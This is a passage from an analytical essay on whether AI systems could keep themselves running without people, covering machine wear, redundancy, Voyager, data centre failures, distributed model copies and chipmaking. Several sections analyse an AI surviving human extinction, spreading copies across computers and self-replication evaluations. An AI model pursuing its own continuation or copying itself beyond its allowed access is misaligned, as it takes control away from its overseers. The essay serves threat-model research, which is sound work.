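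Repair lengthens a machine's life but takes time away from copying. If machines spend a fraction f of their time on repairs, the growth rate becomes (1 − f)/τ − 1/T. Suppose a machine takes a year to copy itself (τ = 1) and, without repairs, lasts only a year (T = 1), so the population stays constant. If spending 30 per cent of their time on repairs let the machines last five years, the population would grow at a rate of 0.5 a year and double in about 17 months.

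Wear makes slow replication a bigger problem, because machines must last long enough to replace themselves. If the lunar machines described by Metzger and colleagues took ten years per generation, as they might with commercial printers, they would need to last well over ten years in abrasive dust just to maintain their numbers.

### Redundancy and its limits

Designers protect against failure by adding spare capacity. If a system needs only one pump but has three that fail independently, and each has a 1 per cent chance of being out of action, the chance that all three are out at once is one in a million.

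Without repair, extra machines add little life. If n machines run side by side, each with the same constant failure rate, the average time until the last one fails is (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/n) times the average life of one. It takes four machines to double that life, 11 to triple it and 31 to quadruple it. Spares that stay switched off do better, as long as they don't age in storage.

Redundancy helps much more when repairs are quick. Suppose two machines each fail once a year on average, and either can do the job alone. Without repair, the pair lasts an average of a year and a half. If repairs take a day, the average time until both are down is about 184 years, because the second machine would have to fail during the one day the first is being repaired.

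That result assumes that the machines fail independently. If one failure in 20 disables both machines together, the average drops from 184 years to about 18, and neither faster repairs nor a third machine of the same type would help much. Copies of one AI model on one type of chip share every flaw in the model and the chip, so even a thousand of them may offer little protection against a failure with a shared cause. Different designs would be safer, but each would need its own parts and tools. A system limited to a few kinds of parts, so that it can make them all, would have less of this protection.

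Spares also fail without anyone noticing. A backup generator that breaks on average once in ten years and is tested once a year will be broken about 5 per cent of the time. The problem is worse with computers that keep running but give wrong answers. A commenter on the LessWrong forum post *Von Neumann's critique of automata theory and logic* points out that engineers now design systems that recover from crashes, but that recovering from a wrong computation is harder.

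Von Neumann studied this problem in *Probabilistic Logics and the Synthesis of Reliable Organisms from Unreliable Components*, lectures he gave in 1952 and published in 1956. He began with a simple memory circuit that has a small chance e of making an error in each cycle. The chance that its content is still correct after s cycles is 1/2 + 1/2 × (1 − 2e)^s. If e is 0.5 per cent, the chance is 68 per cent after 100 cycles and barely above 50 per cent after 500. Gács (1986), who continued this line of work, concluded that information stored in an unreliable computer "must be actively maintained".

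Von Neumann's remedy was to feed the same information to three identical machines and take the majority result. If each machine is wrong with probability p, independently of the others, and the component that counts the votes errs with probability e, the result is wrong with probability of at most

e + (1 − 2e)(3p² − 2p³).

If three machines are each wrong 1 per cent of the time, a perfect vote-counter will return a wrong majority only about once in 3,400 times. But the result can never be more reliable than the vote-counter. If every component, including the vote-counter, errs with probability e, repeated voting reduces the error to about e + 3e², provided e is below one in six. At one in six or above, each round of voting makes the result worse, until it is no better than chance.

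Voting throughout a whole computation takes far more components. Von Neumann's first method roughly tripled their number for every step in the longest chain of operations, and it needed components that err less than 0.73 per cent of the time. A chain of 160 steps would need about 2 × 10⁷⁶ components, which he compared to the number of electrons in the universe.

His better method, multiplexing, replaces each wire with a bundle of N wires. A bundle means "yes" if at least 93 per cent of its wires are active and "no" if at most 7 per cent are. After each operation, an extra stage mixes the wires and takes majority votes among them, which pushes the bundle back towards all active or all inactive. This works only if components make errors less than about 1.07 per cent of the time. With an error rate of 0.5 per cent, a computer with 2,500 vacuum tubes would need bundles of 14,000 wires to run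 for eight hours between errors. Adding 25 per cent more wires to each bundle would make the computer 1,600 times more reliable.

A reliable machine can be made of unreliable parts, but only if the parts are already fairly good. Von Neumann called the method impractical for the components of his day. The neurophysiologist Warren McCulloch recalled in *Reliable Systems Using Unreliable Units* that von Neumann was unhappy with his own findings because they required better neurons than he could expect in real brains.

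The result also has limited bearing on wear, because von Neumann assumed that each component has the same chance of error regardless of its age and history, an assumption he called "unrealistic". A component that errs 0.5 per cent of the time when new may pass the 1.07 per cent limit as it ages, and beyond that limit no amount of multiplexing can make the machine reliable. Permanent failures can even make voting harmful. A group of three voting machines needs two to be working, so without repair it lasts on average only five-sixths as long as one machine alone.

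### The Voyager probes

The two Voyager probes, launched in 1977 and designed to last five years, are the best-known machines to have run for decades without physical repair. Both were still in contact with Earth in November 2026, though Voyager 1 was no longer sending usable data. They are the longest-running spacecraft, so they show what is possible rather than typical. The lack of rain, oxygen and dust in space also helped them last.

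The Voyager probes get their power from the heat of decaying plutonium, which nobody can replenish. According to NASA JPL's *NASA's Voyager 1 Conserves Power, Resolves Brief Communications Pause*, each probe loses about 4 watts a year. The ground crew has responded by switching equipment off. Fox News' *NASA shuts off Voyager 1 instrument to save power* reports that seven of the ten original sets of instruments were off by April 2026, in an order that the scientists and engineers had agreed years earlier. In September 2026 the crew switched from three devices that help to keep Voyager 1 warm to three others on board that use less power. They had to change all three at once to keep the heat properly distributed. Without the change, they would have had to give up another instrument as early as summer 2027.

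Voyager 1's engineers have also worked around broken parts. In November 2023 the spacecraft began to send unreadable data, and the engineers suspected one of its three computers. According to EEJournal, they sent that computer a "poke" command in March 2024. The reply was still not normal data, but an engineer with NASA's Deep Space Network, the antennas that communicate with distant spacecraft, recognised part of it as a copy of the computer's memory. About 3 per cent of the memory was corrupt. The team also had to consult old engineering documents and manuals, according to Universe Today.

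The cause was a single failed chip that nobody could repair. NASA JPL's *NASA's Voyager 1 Resumes Sending Engineering Updates to Earth* explains how the engineers moved the code it had held. No other part of the memory had room for all of it, so they cut the code into sections, stored them in different places, and corrected every reference to the old locations. They sent the first section on 18 April 2024 and learned two days later that it worked.

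Voyager 1 can handle some faults by itself. In October 2026 it fell silent for two days, then resumed contact before engineers had sent any commands to fix it. One group of thrusters had gone offline and its backup had switched on automatically. But this response only stabilizes the probe and pauses normal operations to give engineers time to find the cause. On 14 November the data stopped again, although the radio signal continued. Live Science's *NASA reports computer 'anomaly' on Voyager 1 following historic light-day milestone* reports that the onboard computer was again the likely cause. Later that month, Antena 3's *Voyager 1, în pericol*, relaying CNN, reported that NASA had not yet solved the problem.

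Engineers on Earth have helped Voyager 1 only by diagnosing faults, sending new code and deciding what to give up. A capable AI could in principle do the same for ageing equipment on Earth, without waiting two days for each reply. Voyager is therefore good evidence that clever management can keep hardware working far beyond its design life. But the probe has survived by doing less and less. Hackaday's *Voyager 1 Stops Sending Data, Reaches One Light-Day From Earth* (2026) lists failing memory chips, clogged fuel lines and a fading power supply, and no instruction from Earth can replace any of them.

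### How living cells do it

Living things last by continuously replacing their parts. A cell breaks down its proteins, damaged or not, into amino acids and uses these to build new proteins. Many proteins last only hours or days. An adult human makes and breaks down about 250 to 300 grams of protein a day but eats only about a third as much, so most of the material is reused. The body also replaces whole cells: the lining of the gut renews itself in less than a week, and red blood cells last about four months.

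The cell has two advantages over a machine economy. It builds all its proteins from the same 20 amino acids, and it uses one type of machine, the ribosome, to do so. A ribosome can make any protein if it has the right instructions, so a cell doesn't need new machinery to make a different part. Ribosomes consist of RNA and protein, and they build the protein parts of their own replacements.

A robot's bearings, magnets, batteries and chips are made from different materials in different factories, and each factory wears out in its own way. Scrap is also harder to reuse, because although a steelworks can melt down an old gear, a fab cannot turn a dead chip into a new one. The robots that Wyder and colleagues built from identical bars come closer to the cell's method, but they cannot make the bars.

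Biological repair has limits too. The proteins at the centre of the eye's lens must last a lifetime, and as they deteriorate the lens clouds over. Bodies age and die, and species survive because births keep up with deaths. Protein turnover also takes about a fifth of the energy a person uses at rest, by common estimates. Engineers could gain some of the cell's advantage by designing machines with fewer kinds of parts, and factories that can make many kinds. But general-purpose tools are usually slower than specialised ones, so such a system would gain closure but take longer to replicate, and its machines would have to last longer as a result.

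## How long data centres and distributed copies would last

If everyone died tomorrow, most AI data centres would probably lose electricity and stop within a few days, although many of their chips could have worked for years longer. A few sites with their own power might continue for months or years with fewer and fewer working machines. An AI with copies on many computers would be more likely to have at least one copy survive, but the number of working computers would still fall.

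### What would fail first

A data centre on the public grid would lose the things it depends on in roughly this order:

| Part | How long it might last without people | What would end it |
|---|---|---|
| Public grid | Hours to a few days, perhaps weeks where most power is hydroelectric | Faults, imbalance, no fuel deliveries |
| Data centre batteries | Minutes | They only cover the gap until the generators start |
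| Backup generators | One to four days | Empty fuel tanks |
| Cooling | Minutes if the pumps stop, days if it needs mains water, months or years if it is a sealed loop | Heat, leaks, clogged filters |
| Long-distance networks | Hours to days | Loss of power at relay stations |
| Network inside the building | Years | Failed cables and switches |
| Server power supplies and storage | Several years | Worn fans, capacitors and drives |
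| Accelerators | About half left after seven years | Random faults, then wear |

The ranges for power, cooling and long-distance networks are rules of thumb, since nobody has tested them by leaving a working site unattended. Failure records from clusters support the longer ranges for the equipment inside the building, but people were maintaining those clusters.

The grid would fail early because supply has to match demand at every moment. Automatic controls correct small differences, but only within a limited range, which operators restore by starting and stopping power stations. A coal station may have weeks of fuel in its yard, but people drive the machines that move it towards the boilers. Gas-fired stations need pipelines with working compressors. With nobody to fix faults, power stations would disconnect themselves one after another to avoid damage, and each loss would put more strain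 on the rest.

Diesel generators would then run until their tanks were empty. More fuel would not keep them running for long, because their engines need fresh oil and filters after a few hundred hours.

### Sites with their own power

Solar power needs no fuel deliveries. Panels lose only about half a per cent of their output a year, while the inverters that convert their current and the batteries that store it typically last 10 to 15 years. But many solar sites would stop when the grid did, because ordinary inverters switch off in a blackout to avoid electrocuting repair crews. A site built to run without the grid would keep working. If its batteries wore out, it could still run by day, though the daily heating and cooling would crack the chips' solder joints sooner.

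A hydroelectric station also needs no fuel deliveries, and people already run many small ones remotely. It might keep running for weeks or perhaps a few years before debris blocked the intake, a bearing wore out, or a fault stopped the turbine with nobody there to restart it.

A nuclear reactor can run for 18 months to two years between refuellings, but without people it would probably stop within days or weeks. Its safety systems shut it down when something goes wrong, and losing its connection to the grid is often enough to trigger them. It then needs operators to restart it.

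A private power supply also has to cope with sudden changes in demand. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta's account of building its Llama 3 language models, describes tens of thousands of GPUs starting or pausing together, which instantly changed the site's demand by tens of megawatts and strained even the public grid. A site running alone would need large batteries, or software that changed the chips' workload gradually.

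### How few people can run a grid

In 2020 several American grid operators isolated their control-room staff to protect them from COVID-19, which showed how few people can direct a large grid. At the New York Independent System Operator (NYISO), 37 volunteers lived in trailers at its two control centres for eight weeks. According to NYISO's *Keeping the Lights on in Unprecedented Times* (2026), 31 of them were operators and the rest managed, cooked or looked after the buildings. Daily Energy Insider's *In isolation, NYISO volunteers work to keep power running* reports that only seven people were on duty at a time. The grid they directed serves nearly 20 million people.

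PJM, whose grid covers all or part of 13 states and the District of Columbia, turned its training simulator into a third control room and housed a group of dispatchers for 11 weeks. Each of the three rooms could run the whole system by itself (IEEE Power & Energy Magazine, 2022).

The two crews stopped isolating after eight and eleven weeks because their employers no longer needed them to, so those periods are not limits. But the crews only made decisions for the grid, which seven people can do if thousands of others do the physical work. According to PJM's *2020 in Review*, about 90 per cent of PJM's staff worked remotely that year, while the utilities' crews repaired lines after tornadoes and hurricanes. Power stations kept their own staff, and outside suppliers restocked the New York trailers.

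An AI might be able to take over those seven jobs. Greentech Media's *Coronavirus Pushes New York's Grid Operators to Work and Live in Isolation* describes operators who train for months to use software that shows tens of thousands of data points, updated every six seconds. Software can read that much data more easily than people can. But the AI would face harder conditions than the operators did. When demand in New York fell during the lockdown, NYISO's operators had to stop voltages from rising too high. Demand would fall much further if everyone died, and the AI would have no crews to send to a damaged line.

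### What breaks in large clusters

The best public records of AI hardware failures come from training runs, in which thousands of chips work together on one model. Meta trained the largest Llama 3 model on 16,384 GPUs. Over 54 days, the run had 419 unexpected interruptions, about one every three hours. Meta attributed about 78 per cent of them to confirmed or suspected hardware problems. Faulty GPUs caused 148 interruptions, and faults in the GPUs' memory caused another 72. Power supplies and solid-state drives caused three each.

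The 220 GPU and memory faults are equivalent to a fault in about 9 per cent of the GPUs each year. This is only a rough guide to permanent losses. The true rate would be lower if some of the chips worked again after a restart. Counting every type of GPU fault in Meta's list would raise the estimate to about 11 per cent.

Staff had to intervene significantly only three times during the training, because automation handled everything else. But software can only stop using a broken server, not repair it, so without technicians the number of working servers would have fallen even if the training had continued smoothly.

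*Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) describes a later Meta run on about 32,000 GPUs. Memory had become the most common cause of interruptions, accounting for 155 of 678, while the cooling system caused only two. Another cause was a bug in the solid-state drives' built-in software that stopped them from storing new data. Automation found and removed the affected servers. An unattended site that used the same drives throughout could lose many of them to a bug like this, with nobody to replace them.

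Salpekar and colleagues estimate that a cluster of 100,000 GPUs has one failure every 18 minutes. Ordinary training stops when any GPU fails and takes up to 10 minutes to restart, so the cluster does useful work only 44 per cent of the time. They raised this to 80 per cent by dividing the cluster into groups that each hold a copy of the model, so most groups can continue while one recovers.

These figures overstate how fragile a data centre would be if it only ran finished models, because a failure in one server would then stop only the copies using that server. An unattended site would therefore become unable to train a large successor long before it became unable to run its existing models.

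Failures of shared equipment are more dangerous than GPU errors. Cui, Ranjan and colleagues (2025), in *Characterizing GPU Resilience and Impact on AI/HPC Systems*, studied 855 days of records from Delta, a University of Illinois system with 1,168 GPUs. The average GPU server was available 99.5 per cent of the time. GPU errors caused none of the eight system-wide outages. Three came from the network, two from the file system, two from maintenance and one from a tornado that disturbed the power supply.

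Excluding maintenance, that is about one outage every 140 days, and engineers had to restart the system each time. An AI with the right permissions could do many restarts remotely, but only if the equipment it used to send commands still worked. Recovery also depends on monitoring. On Delta, one memory error continued for 17 days because nothing had alerted the staff to reset the GPU.

Estimates of network failures vary widely. *MCCL* (2026), a paper on communication between GPUs, uses an illustrative average lifetime of five years per link, at which a cluster with 100,000 links would have its first failure in less than half an hour. *The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026) quotes figures from the Chinese company Alibaba, where 0.057 per cent of the links between servers and switches failed each month. At that rate, 100,000 links would have about two failures a day, roughly a thirtieth of the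 number in the *MCCL* example. About 0.05 per cent of Alibaba's switches also had a crash or critical error each month. If these rates held as the equipment aged, the network inside a building would outlast the accelerators.

### Errors that nobody notices

A faulty chip may also keep running and return wrong answers without warning, which engineers call silent data corruption. According to *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training* (2025), most cases in large training runs come from hidden defects that appear only under certain conditions or after enough stress over the hardware's life. An ageing data centre would therefore probably have more cases each year.

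Faulty chips are hard to find because they rarely err. *Silent Data Corruption by 10x Test Escapes Threatens Reliable Computing* (2025) reports that the median defective AI accelerator gave 916,000 wrong outputs per billion hours of checking, or about one every 45 days. The errors also tend to look normal. In *The Anatomy of Silent Data Corruption* (2026), Tung, Huang and colleagues simulated permanent faults in the circuits of an Nvidia GPU. Only about 1 per cent of the silent errors produced infinity or an invalid number, which software could easily catch.

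If a chip produces a wrong number while running a model, it may spoil one answer, but during training the error can change the model itself. *TrainSDC* (2026) found that some errors fade as training continues, while others bias later updates and do lasting damage. The errors that were largest at first were not always the most harmful.

In Meta's 32,000-GPU run, silent corruption and other numerical errors caused 37 interruptions. Engineers traced them all to seven servers, in some cases after several days of investigation. In one case, 32 neighbouring numbers out of the model's two trillion had become enormous. Salpekar and colleagues now look for bad servers by running exactly the same training on each and comparing the results. A capable AI could do this without hands, but the tests would take computing time away from the site's other work. The AI would also be running on the chips it was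 checking, so it would have to compare results from several machines before trusting any of them.

### Microsoft's underwater data centre

Project Natick is the nearest thing to a test of an unattended data centre. In June 2018 Microsoft lowered a steel cylinder containing 864 servers to the seabed off Scotland's Orkney Islands, then retrieved it two years later. Dry nitrogen filled the cylinder, seawater cooled the servers, and nobody could get in to make repairs. The servers failed at one-eighth the rate of a comparison group on land.

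Microsoft's engineers suspected two main reasons: nitrogen is less corrosive than oxygen, and nobody was there to knock the equipment. If they were right, servers might last slightly longer in an empty building than in a staffed one, at least while the air stayed clean and dry. But the analysis was still preliminary when Microsoft announced the result, and the trial did not separate the two effects.

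Natick is good evidence that ordinary servers can run for two years without physical maintenance. It is much weaker evidence about AI servers. The whole cylinder used 240 kilowatts, or about 280 watts per server, while a single high-end AI accelerator can use 700 watts or more. A sealed container of accelerators would have to shed far more heat, so its chips might age faster.

The experiment also depended on people outside the cylinder. Orkney's grid supplied its power, and Microsoft's team monitored it from land. It ran for two years, though the designers had hoped that such a data centre would run for up to five without maintenance. After five years, they planned to bring each container back to the surface and fill it with new computers.

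### If nobody replaced the chips

Suppose a site with reliable power and cooling starts with 100,000 accelerators, loses 9 per cent of those remaining each year and replaces none. The share left after t years is 0.91ᵗ, so half remain after ln 0.5 / ln 0.91, or about 7.3 years. About 39,000 remain after ten years and 15,000 after twenty.

The number of usable servers may fall much faster than the number of working chips. AI servers often contain eight accelerators, and a large model may need all eight. If failures are independent, only 47 per cent of servers have all eight working after one year. After 7.3 years, half the chips, or 50,000, still work, but the chance that all eight in a given server work is 1 in 256, so only about 49 of the site's 12,500 servers would be complete.

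Robots that could move working chips between servers would solve most of this problem, because they could fill 6,250 servers with the same 50,000 chips. Even without robots, software could help by running a smaller or more compressed model on fewer chips. If a server needed only four working chips, about 64 per cent of the original servers would still be usable.

The site could also run fewer chips at a time. If it ran 10,000 and kept 90,000 switched off as spares, it would lose about 900 a year, so the spares would in theory last a century. Robots would have to install the spares unless they were already in wired-up servers. But the pumps, power supplies and batteries would fail long before the spares ran out.

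These calculations assume that old chips fail no more often than new ones. If the chips also wore out at an average age of six years, with a standard deviation of one year, about 1 per cent would remain after eight years instead of 47 per cent. Six years is the middle of AI Impacts' estimate of a GPU's life, but the standard deviation is invented for illustration. If filling a sealed building with nitrogen cut the 9 per cent annual failure rate to an eighth, as nitrogen may have done for Natick's servers, failures at that rate would leave half the chips working after about 60 years, but wear would almost certainly destroy them first.

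A loss of power could shut down a data centre long before its chips wear out, so a site with old chips and a working solar plant could run for many years longer than one with new chips and an empty diesel tank.

### Copies on many computers

Spreading copies over many places protects an AI against local damage, but only for a while. Suppose it has copies at 20 sites, each with its own power, and each site has an independent 80 per cent chance of failing in any year. The chance that at least one site is still running is 99 per cent after one year, 56 per cent after two and 15 per cent after three, because fewer sites remain each year. Adding more sites would delay the loss of the last copy, but preventing it would require repairing or replacing the sites that fail.

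Data centres holding copies of the same model would not be fully independent. Those on the same grid would lose power together, and copies running on the same type of computer would share the same flaws. If one such flaw had a 10 per cent chance of stopping every copy in the first year, adding more copies could not raise the chance of surviving that year above 90 per cent.

Distance also makes it hard to combine many small computers into one large one. Volunteer projects such as Folding@home, which simulates proteins, avoid the problem by splitting their work into pieces that each computer can finish alone. A large language model is harder to split because its parts exchange data constantly. In Meta's network, messages between GPUs in different buildings take 30 times as long as messages within a rack, so Salpekar and colleagues kept each copy of the model within one building. Home internet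 connections are far slower, so an AI spread over ordinary computers would probably have to use small models that each fit on one machine, or answer very slowly.

Once long-distance networks lost power, the surviving copies could no longer communicate. A solar-powered site might have plenty of chips but no working pump, while another site had spare pumps but no power. The copies at these sites could not tell each other what they needed or supply it.

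Copying an AI's software can look like growth even though it adds no hardware. If an AI starts on 1 per cent of the computers that can run it, it can multiply a hundredfold at most. Copying a file takes minutes or hours, so the AI could reach that limit quickly. After that, it would need more efficient software or new computers to run more copies.

Research on AI self-replication mostly concerns this copying of software. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI, tracks how well models perform some of the skills involved. Its first *Frontier AI Trends Report* gives results for 11 of the 20 evaluations in its test set. The best model from early 2023 succeeded less than 5 per cent of the time, but two models had exceeded 60 per cent by summer 2025.

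The institute considered those models unlikely to succeed in real conditions. Its tests are simplified versions of real tasks, and in practice an AI would have to complete many steps in a row without anyone noticing. The models did best on the early steps and struggled with the later ones. AI models have become more capable since 2025, so the scores are probably out of date. But even a model that passed every test would only have shown that it could move onto computers that people built and kept running.

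## Making replacement chips without people

An AI can copy its software onto more computers, but only new chips can replace the ones that fail. It may not need many new chips. The site in the earlier example, with 100,000 accelerators and about 55 failures a day, would need about 20,000 replacements a year. A fab that starts 100,000 wafers a month begins work on 20,000 processors in about five hours. But making even one processor requires nearly every kind of machine in the fab, along with the factories that supply the fab.

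### From silicon to accelerator

Chipmaking begins with quartz, which furnaces and chemical plants turn into silicon with at most about one foreign atom per billion. A machine melts the silicon and slowly draws out a single large crystal, which saws slice into discs called wafers. The standard wafer is 300 millimetres across and less than a millimetre thick.

The fab then builds the circuits on the wafer layer by layer. For a typical layer, machines:

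1. deposit a thin film of metal, insulator or semiconductor;
2. coat it with photoresist, a chemical that changes when light hits it;
3. project a pattern onto the resist using a mask, which works like a stencil (this is lithography);
4. wash away part of the resist and etch the film underneath;
5. strip off the remaining resist, clean and polish the wafer, and inspect it.

For some layers they also dope the silicon, firing in atoms of elements such as boron or phosphorus to change how it conducts electricity.

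The most advanced accelerators use "3-nanometre" chips, a trade name for a generation of technology, not a measurement. The chip analyst Dylan Patel said on a podcast in 2026 that a 3-nanometre wafer needs about 70 rounds of lithography and thousands of process steps in all. At a day to a day and a half per round, a common rule of thumb, a wafer spends roughly 10 to 15 weeks in the fab.

The finished wafer holds only processors. Other fabs make the memory chips, and other machines thin them, stack them and wire the layers together. A packaging plant cuts up the processor wafer and mounts each good chip beside several memory stacks, often on a shared slice of silicon. To make accelerators, an AI would therefore have to run memory fabs as well as processor fabs. Patel estimates that a gigawatt of Nvidia's Rubin accelerators requires about 61,000 wafers of processors and other logic chips, and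 170,000 wafers of memory.

Pirrone, Fricano and Fazio (2025), in *Quantifying Systemic Vulnerability in the Foundation Model Industry*, compare this kind of dependence to the failed O-ring seal that destroyed the space shuttle Challenger. Their model multiplies several inputs to get output, so if one falls to zero, no surplus of the others can make up for it. They write that a new advanced fab costs more than $20 billion and takes five years to build. TSMC's recent plans are consistent with that cost. James (2026), in *TSMC commits another $100 billion to Arizona*, reports that the $100 billion should pay for at least four more fabs and some packaging plants, or up to $25 billion per fab.

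### The lithography machine

About 20 of the 70 rounds of lithography on a 3-nanometre wafer use extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) light, and only ASML sells the machines that produce it. In these machines, a laser hits each falling droplet of molten tin three times. The first two pulses reshape the droplet, and the third heats it enough to emit light with a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres. Air and glass absorb this light, so it must travel through a vacuum and bounce off a series of extremely precise mirrors. The mask and the wafer move in opposite directions during each exposure, and successive layers must line up to within about 3 nanometres.

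The light source comes from San Diego, the stage that moves the mask comes from Connecticut, and the wafer stage and optics come from Europe. The German company Zeiss makes the most important optics, and Patel guesses that fewer than a thousand of its employees work on them. ASML assembles the machine in the Netherlands, takes it apart, flies it to the customer, then rebuilds and tests it, which takes many months.

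ASML had 5,100 suppliers and more than 44,000 employees, according to its *Strategic report* for 2025. These figures cover all of ASML's products, so they don't show how many firms an EUV machine needs. Patel puts the supply chain at over 10,000 firms, including the suppliers' own suppliers. According to Tom's Hardware's *ASML reports record $13 billion quarter, vows to expand capacity* (2026), ASML sold 17 EUV machines in one quarter for $4.59 billion, or about $270 million each.

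### Why cleanliness matters so much

A chip usually fails if a speck of dust or a flaw in a film breaks its circuit. Suppose these defects land at random, with an average of D per square centimetre. A chip of area A then has DA defects on average, and its chance of having none is the yield:

Y = exp(−DA)

For a large accelerator chip of 8 cm², a fab with 0.1 defects per cm² has a yield of about 45 per cent, while a fab with 1 defect per cm² has a yield of about 0.03 per cent. A wafer has room for about 64 of these chips, so the first fab gets about 29 working chips from each wafer, while the second has to process about 46 wafers to get one. The tenfold increase in defects cuts output per wafer by a factor of more than 1,300.

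Real fabs do somewhat better than this formula implies, because defects tend to cluster and several may land on the same chip. A common correction is Y = (1 + DA/α)^(−α), where a smaller α means more clustering. With α = 2, the two yields become 51 and 4 per cent. Designers also include spare circuits, so a chip with a few bad ones is still usable. Nvidia's A100 accelerator, for example, has 128 processing blocks, but Nvidia switches on only 108.

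Processing errors also compound. If each of 1,000 steps ruins one wafer in a thousand, only 37 per cent of wafers survive, compared with 90 per cent if each step ruins one in ten thousand. A single faulty input can ruin many wafers. In 2019, a bad batch of photoresist cost TSMC about $550 million of revenue in one quarter.

At a yield of 45 per cent, the site that needs 20,000 accelerators a year would need about 690 processor wafers a year, assuming each accelerator has one large chip. By Patel's ratio of memory to processor wafers, it would also need about 2,100 memory wafers. At a yield of 0.03 per cent, it would need more than 900,000 processor wafers. A small AI population would therefore need a fab almost as clean as TSMC's, or chips that tolerate more defects.

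### What people still do in a fab

Advanced fabs already automate most of the work of moving and processing wafers. Vehicles on overhead rails carry the wafers between machines in sealed pods. Software selects the next machine, loads its settings and uses measurements of earlier wafers to correct many small errors. People would mostly hinder this work, because their skin and clothing shed particles that can contaminate the wafers.

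Technicians do the maintenance. An etching machine, for instance, slowly coats its chamber with residue and wears away some of its parts. A technician has to open the chamber, clean it, replace the worn rings and seals, restore the vacuum, and run test wafers before production resumes. A wrong seal that looks almost identical to the right one could spoil many wafers before anyone noticed. Engineers trace the causes of defects, change the settings for each step and introduce new processes. Specialists from the equipment makers install and repair the most complicated machines.

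In their debate about self-sufficient AI, Cotra and Lee disagreed about how strong the incentive is to automate the remaining work. Lee suspected that fabs had already automated most routine tasks and kept people mainly for repairs. He said replacing those workers would save wages but might not make a fab run much faster. Cotra thought the larger reward would come from building more fabs, since AI companies already want more chips than TSMC can make.

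Automation also creates new ways for a fab to fail. In 2018 a computer virus on a newly installed machine spread through TSMC's network and disrupted several fabs for up to three days, until staff restored the equipment. A fab run entirely by AI would need to recover from faults in the software that runs it.

### Know-how that nobody wrote down

Lee's thought experiment about restarting the fabs without their workers is about tacit knowledge. He imagines thousands of people in Taiwan who each know something very specific, such as the settings one machine needs to avoid a particular problem. He thinks the difficulty of passing on this knowledge may limit American fabs more than a labour shortage does.

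Cotra gave two answers. The first is that companies will train AI systems to do this work because it will be profitable, using reinforcement learning, a method that rewards successful attempts. The AIs would then already know how to do it when the people disappeared. The second is that very capable AIs could read the textbooks, do the job badly at first, and improve by experiment.

TSMC's expansion into Arizona is a useful test because the company was trying to reproduce its own process. It announced the project in 2020, but in 2023 it delayed production, blaming a shortage of skilled workers to install equipment, and brought in experienced technicians from Taiwan. *Trump Marks TSMC's Fifth Arizona Expansion Phase* (IBTimes UK, 2026) reports that the first fab reached volume production in late 2024 and that TSMC now employs more than 3,500 people in the state. *TSMC's Arizona expansion moves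 past initial hurdles* (Chen, 2026) reports that the expansion now contributes to profits.

TSMC's Arizona fabs will be a generation behind those in Taiwan. The company chose to introduce its newest processes at home first, and Taiwan's government also wants them to stay there for a time. *The myth of AI sovereignty*, a World Economic Forum opinion article, treats the gap as proof that a company can move its factories but not its "learning curves". But the technology that TSMC did move seems to work well. In 2024 the head of its American business said that early yields in Arizona were about four percentage points higher than at comparable plants in Taiwan. Experienced people brought much of the know-how to Arizona.

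China's chip industry also relied on people moving there. An episode of the Dwarkesh Podcast recounts how Richard Chang brought a large group of Taiwanese engineers to Shanghai, and its guest attributes many of China's advances in chipmaking to talent from Taiwan. In the 1970s, the sociologist Harry Collins studied laboratories trying to build a new type of laser and found that none succeeded from written instructions alone. Intel addressed this problem with a policy called "Copy Exactly!", under which each new fab reproduced even details that seemed irrelevant, because the engineers could not be sure which ones affected yield.

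These cases support Cotra's first answer only if AI systems learn from the experts while they are still available. That seems most likely in large fabs, where machines already record temperatures, pressures and gas flows, and better yields are worth billions. It seems less likely at a small supplier that makes one unusual component. Clara Collier, the moderator, raised this objection, and Cotra replied that general-purpose robots would eventually learn those jobs too.

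Sometimes even the experts do not know what makes a process work. The United States stopped making Fogbank, a secret material in some of its nuclear warheads, in 1989, and later dismantled the plant. When it needed more in the 2000s, few of the original workers were left and the records were incomplete. Engineers built a new plant and followed the old process as best they could, but the product was faulty. After spending tens of millions of dollars, they found that the original process had depended on an impurity that modern purification removed from one of the ingredients. The original workers had not known that the impurity mattered, so an AI trained to imitate them might not have known either. Engineers recovered the process by experiment, which is good evidence for Cotra's second answer, but it took them years for one material.

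Making a chip takes thousands of steps, and an AI could not speed up its experiments just by thinking faster. If a wafer takes 15 weeks to finish, ten experiments that each depend on the previous result take almost three years. An AI could save time by testing many settings at once or by stopping wafers after a few steps. But some problems appear only when many steps interact, so it would still need to run some wafers through the whole process.

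It would also have limited time, because at the failure rate in Meta's records, half of a site's accelerators would be gone after about seven years. An AI that already knew most of the work might restore production in that time. One starting from textbooks would have to relearn how to make processors, memory and chipmaking equipment all at once, while its computing power shrank and the idle fabs decayed.

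### A simpler way to make chips

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, argues that today's supply chains are poor evidence of how simple chipmaking could be, because people designed them to make chips cheaply in huge numbers, not to minimise the number of machines or suppliers. An AI that needed only a few chips could use methods that no company would consider because they are too slow and take too much equipment. He gives the example of electron-beam lithography, which he tentatively thinks depends on much simpler technology than EUV.

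The easiest way to simplify chipmaking is to make an older generation of chips. TSMC made Nvidia's A100, a leading accelerator when it came out in 2020, with a 7-nanometre process that uses deep-ultraviolet machines instead of EUV machines and prints the finest layers in several passes. Deep-ultraviolet machines are simpler but still very hard to make, and only ASML and the Japanese company Nikon sell the type this process needs.

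Patel gives the A100's speed as 312 trillion operations a second in the 16-bit number format common in AI, against 1,000 to 2,000 trillion for Nvidia's Blackwell generation and about 5,000 trillion for Rubin. Rubin is about 16 times as fast as the A100, but it joins two large processor chips in one package, so the gap per chip is about eight times. Some of the gain came from better design, which an AI could apply to older technology. Patel warns that operations per second understate the disadvantage of older chips. Large models run across many chips, and data moves within a chip at tens or even hundreds of terabytes a second but between chips at only about one. Each older chip has less computing power, so more of the data has to move between chips.

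An AI could use even older technology. Google's first TPU, an accelerator that entered service in 2015, used 28-nanometre chips. It could do 92 trillion 8-bit operations a second, about a seventh of the A100's speed in that format. Its memory was a bigger weakness, delivering 34 gigabytes a second compared with about 1,555 for the first A100. A chip running a compressed language model with 8 billion parameters, each stored in one byte, has to read 8 gigabytes for every token, or piece of a word, that it writes for one user, so the old TPU could write only about four tokens a second. That would be slow but usable for some work, if such a small model were capable enough to run a fab.

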